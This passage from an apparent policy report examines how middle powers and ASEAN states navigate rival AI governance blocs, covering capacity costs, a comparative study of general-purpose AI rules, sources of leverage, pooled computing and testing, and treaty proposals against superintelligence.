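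As of July 2026, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar had joined WAICO, the Philippines and Singapore had joined Pax Silica, and Brunei, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam belonged to neither (Starr (2026), in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*). These memberships may have changed, because China's foreign ministry reported 38 WAICO founders in November, up from 29 in July (Mchunu (2026), in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*).

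An Indonesian minister said WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan had joined both. Washington may not accept dual membership. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which says that Pax Silica signatories cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

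The letter does not name China, so Brookings worries that Washington could also use it against middle powers' independent projects. ASEAN's AI work is a less likely target because ASEAN asks so little of its members. Weak commitments are an advantage here, since states in either the US or the Chinese camp can accept them.

However, ASEAN cannot shield its members from the rivalry. Pax Silica and the trade war were prominent at its November summit, according to The Jakarta Post's *Trade war, Pax Silica in focus at ASEAN summit* (2026). The Star's *Trump's return puts Asean's balancing act to the test* (2026) reported expectations that ASEAN would choose a side without saying so outright.

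### What taking part costs

Every new forum needs officials who understand AI, and few governments have many such officials. Schwab and colleagues found 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but only nine were dedicated AI regulators. Nearly four in five existed before they took on AI, so the officials who attend the meetings often have other rules to enforce. Singapore sends officials to ASEAN, APEC, Pax Silica and the testing network, but a smaller or poorer ministry would have to choose among them.

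Sponsors can also influence what the meetings produce. At the meeting with the US mission, ASEAN's secretary-general welcomed American support for small businesses that adopt AI. China plans centers for AI applications in Southeast Asia. Both offers could help poorer members, but they also create customers for the sponsor's technology. Each sponsor has less reason to fund regulators who might find fault with that technology than to fund its adoption.

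A government might use international work as an excuse for inaction at home. Switzerland comes closest to this in the twenty-jurisdiction study, which found only one Swiss legal text on general-purpose AI. Expert reviewers attributed this to Swiss reliance on the EU's AI Act, which reaches beyond the EU. Canada has given up on a comprehensive AI law in favor of domestic capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. But South Korea and Vietnam both passed binding AI laws while taking part in regional talks.

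The largest drawback for middle powers, which participation does not remove, is that another government can cut off their access to AI models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Allies lost access along with rivals, and nothing in APEC's texts required the US government to consult them.

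Joining an American group doesn't guarantee better treatment either. On November 14, The Star's *Post-Jensen Huang US chip curbs threaten South-East Asia's AI boom* (2026) warned that tighter American rules could stall the region's growth. Two days later, Washington required extra licenses for chip sales to four ASEAN members, including Singapore, a Pax Silica signatory.

### What the least equipped members gain

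Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar have different needs from Singapore or South Korea. Singapore wants other governments to accept its test methods, and South Korea wants to sell chips and models. A government without an AI agency first needs trained staff, computers and reliable internet access. Okolo and Raji report that only 27 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet, and that many universities in poorer countries lack the equipment and specialized teachers for advanced AI courses.

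ASEAN gives its poorer members the same veto and turn as chair as its richer ones. But in 2024, when Laos was chair, ASEAN published an AI guide modeled on Singapore's framework. Chairing helps a government much less when it has no proposal of its own to promote.

The three countries have looked elsewhere for practical help. All three joined WAICO in July 2026, and Laos sent its foreign minister to sign the agreement, as the Vientiane Times reported. Laos and China had already planned a joint AI center to promote cooperation on training and cross-border data, according to The Star's *China, Laos to jointly build AI innovation cooperation centre* (2025). China also intends to widen access to its AI weather-warning platform, which could help a flood-prone country more than another statement of principles would.

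China has promised 5,000 training places over five years. If WAICO's 38 reported founders shared them equally, each would get about 26 a year. That would barely matter to Brazil, but it could noticeably enlarge the group of Lao officials who understand AI. The risk is that countries would depend on China both for the technology and for training the people who evaluate it. An ASEAN program with several donors would reduce this risk, but ASEAN has no comparable offer.

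### Are states in the same forums adopting the same rules?

If regional talks spread good rules, states that meet regularly should come to regulate AI in similar ways. Schwab and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on this. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, they searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of 19 countries and the European Union. Eight of the twenty belong to APEC, but only Singapore belongs to ASEAN.

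The researchers looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking claims about them, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from the original texts and recorded where a full search found nothing. AI models helped extract most of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one against its source. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

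The search found 382 provisions in 101 texts. Eleven jurisdictions had at least one provision in each of the four areas. Only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of these. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions in force. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction had a binding requirement for model developers to test their models or report serious incidents.

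The eight APEC members in the sample have chosen very different approaches.

| APEC member | Main approach to general-purpose AI | Provision on reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A general AI law and a decree under it | Voluntary guidance for financial companies |
| Japan | Official guidance and purchasing rules, with no binding law | Within government purchasing |
| Singapore | Mostly voluntary guidance, with three binding texts | A recommendation with no set threshold |
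| Australia | Mostly guidance, with binding rules for particular sectors | Yes, including voluntary guidance for developers |
| Taiwan | Binding rules for particular sectors and a voluntary general framework | None |
| Canada | Government testing and some binding rules | None |
| Peru | A binding criminal law | None |
| Chile | A bill that had not passed | None |

Schwab and colleagues conclude that Asia-Pacific states are not converging on a shared model, although international forums often treat them as a bloc. South Korea's approach differs from Japan's and Singapore's as much as any of the three differs from the EU's. South Korea and the EU both use computing power to decide which models face stricter rules, but the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while South Korea starts at 10²⁶ and adds two further conditions.

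APEC's AI Initiative was less than nine months old when the search ended, so this evidence does not test it and is more useful for judging older forums. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions support the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began in 2023 to set expectations for advanced AI. They have addressed many of the same subjects without accepting the same duties.

The study has other limits. The researchers chose the jurisdictions partly for the languages they could read, and left out Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. They also excluded military and national security rules. Their categories came partly from EU law, which favors the EU in any comparison. A rule's legal form can also mislead. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

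The results show a gap that governments could fill without a treaty. Eleven jurisdictions have created a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. South Korea or Singapore could give its own institute such powers, at least over models sold in its market. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose criticism the study discusses, thinks middle powers cannot control how American developers build AI, so they should concentrate on how companies and public agencies use it. Most of the rules in the study already focus on use.

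### The leverage they have

Middle powers control some things that the leading AI states need. Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia are the four largest net exporters of AI-related hardware, according to IMF figures that Starr cites, and all four belong to APEC. But it is difficult for middle powers to use such strengths without doing greater harm to themselves.

| Source of leverage | Who has it | Main weakness |
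|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe | Their companies would lose sales, and US rules reach some equipment made with American technology |
| Minerals | Australia and Canada, among others | A cutoff would slow new hardware but leave existing models running |
| Data centers | Malaysia and Singapore, among others | Foreign companies own many of the machines, and the best chips are American designs |
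| Markets and public purchasing | The EU, Japan, South Korea and large ASEAN states | Developers can leave small markets or change only their paperwork |
| Skilled people | Most middle powers | Researchers can move to better-paid jobs abroad |

Brookings argues against using chip supplies as a threat. Japan, South Korea and Europe need American processors, models and cloud services as much as the United States needs their equipment and memory chips. This mutual dependence gives Washington a reason for restraint, but open threats could provoke retaliation. Public purchasing is safer, because governments can set conditions for their own contracts without cutting off anyone's supplies.

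### Smaller groups of willing states

Liu argues that middle powers can gain influence by combining their different strengths in small, trusted partnerships instead of each trying to build everything itself. In *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, Tapscott (2026) supports a proposed charter between Canada and the European Union and wants technology and AI governance to be central to it. Such groups can move faster than ASEAN because they leave out governments likely to object.

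The strongest objection to agreements among middle powers is that they leave out the developers that matter most. *The table Carney wants a seat at* (Newman, 2026) argues that private companies, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. A charter between Canada and the EU would not bind an American company unless the members made access to their markets depend on compliance. The EU's market is large enough to make this a serious threat, but a group of, say, Singapore, New Zealand and Chile would have much less to withhold.

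### Shared computing and testing

Brookings proposes that Japan, South Korea and Europe pool what is too expensive for each alone, such as large training runs, computing centers and testing. Each country would keep control over how it used the results. The aim is enough capacity to keep essential services running if a foreign government cuts off access, not parity with the United States. Members would get access in proportion to their contributions, and major spending would need a supermajority so that no single state could block it.

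Money is the main obstacle. Brookings estimates that the effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national programs can supply only tens of billions. The EU plans to build large AI computing centers with €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from investors. The total, about $35 billion, is 5 percent of what five American companies expect to spend in 2026. The computers would also depend on American technology. Noetra, a Japanese project that Brookings sees as a starting point, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

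Government purchasing could help, since EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. One percent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money for the computing centers. Firm government orders helped establish Airbus, Europe's joint aircraft maker. Gaia-X, a European cloud project with little capital and no one clearly responsible for a product, never produced a competitor to the American companies.

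A shared testing center would cost far less and suit ASEAN better. But independent evaluators now examine unreleased models only with the developers' permission, often for days rather than weeks. Members would need to make testing a condition of government contracts, or the center could test only models already on sale. The contribution rule would also have to change for poorer states, because Laos could not afford the contribution.

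### The United Nations

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Supporters value the UN because every member state can take part, including those that smaller forums leave out. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding international treaty on AI. None of the eleven came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia, according to Schwab and colleagues.

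The General Assembly can also adopt a resolution by majority vote, so one objector cannot stop it. But its resolutions on AI do not bind states, and a majority of governments cannot make a company reveal what its models can do. Schwab and colleagues summarize work by the think tank Chatham House, which expects serious global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis. Until then, it sees private control of information about models, rivalry between the powers and weak enforcement as obstacles. Poorer states have many votes at the UN, but they would need the United States and China to cooperate, or richer middle powers to put trade pressure on those two countries.

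### A treaty led by middle powers

The most ambitious proposal would use trade to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* argues that middle powers cannot win the race to build it and would have little protection if a superpower did. It therefore recommends that they form a coalition that could start without either superpower.

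Its members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of outsiders' AI services. If a state pursued forbidden research, all members would jointly impose penalties that could rise from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defense. As membership grew, states would lose more by staying out, much as they did under the ozone treaty.

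The agreement would take effect only when its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population, so that a few early members would not face retaliation alone. The EU, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together easily pass the economic test, but they have only about 9 percent of the world's people. Adding all of ASEAN would bring that to roughly 18 percent, and the group would then need another populous country, such as India, Brazil or Nigeria, to reach the threshold. The population requirement therefore gives poorer states more bargaining power than they have in most AI talks.

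The strongest objection is that the threats might fail when they were most needed. The proposal concedes that a superpower convinced it was close to superintelligence might accept even complete isolation. The United States could also act first by withholding chips, models or military protection, and each member would be tempted to make its own deal. Military action against a nuclear-armed state could start the war that the treaty was meant to prevent.

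*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting instead with a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to detect cheating. This would cover nearly all frontier development from the outset, but it requires the two rivals to agree to terms that neither has yet accepted. Middle powers could help by monitoring the chips and equipment that pass through their territory, but they could not make the agreement happen.
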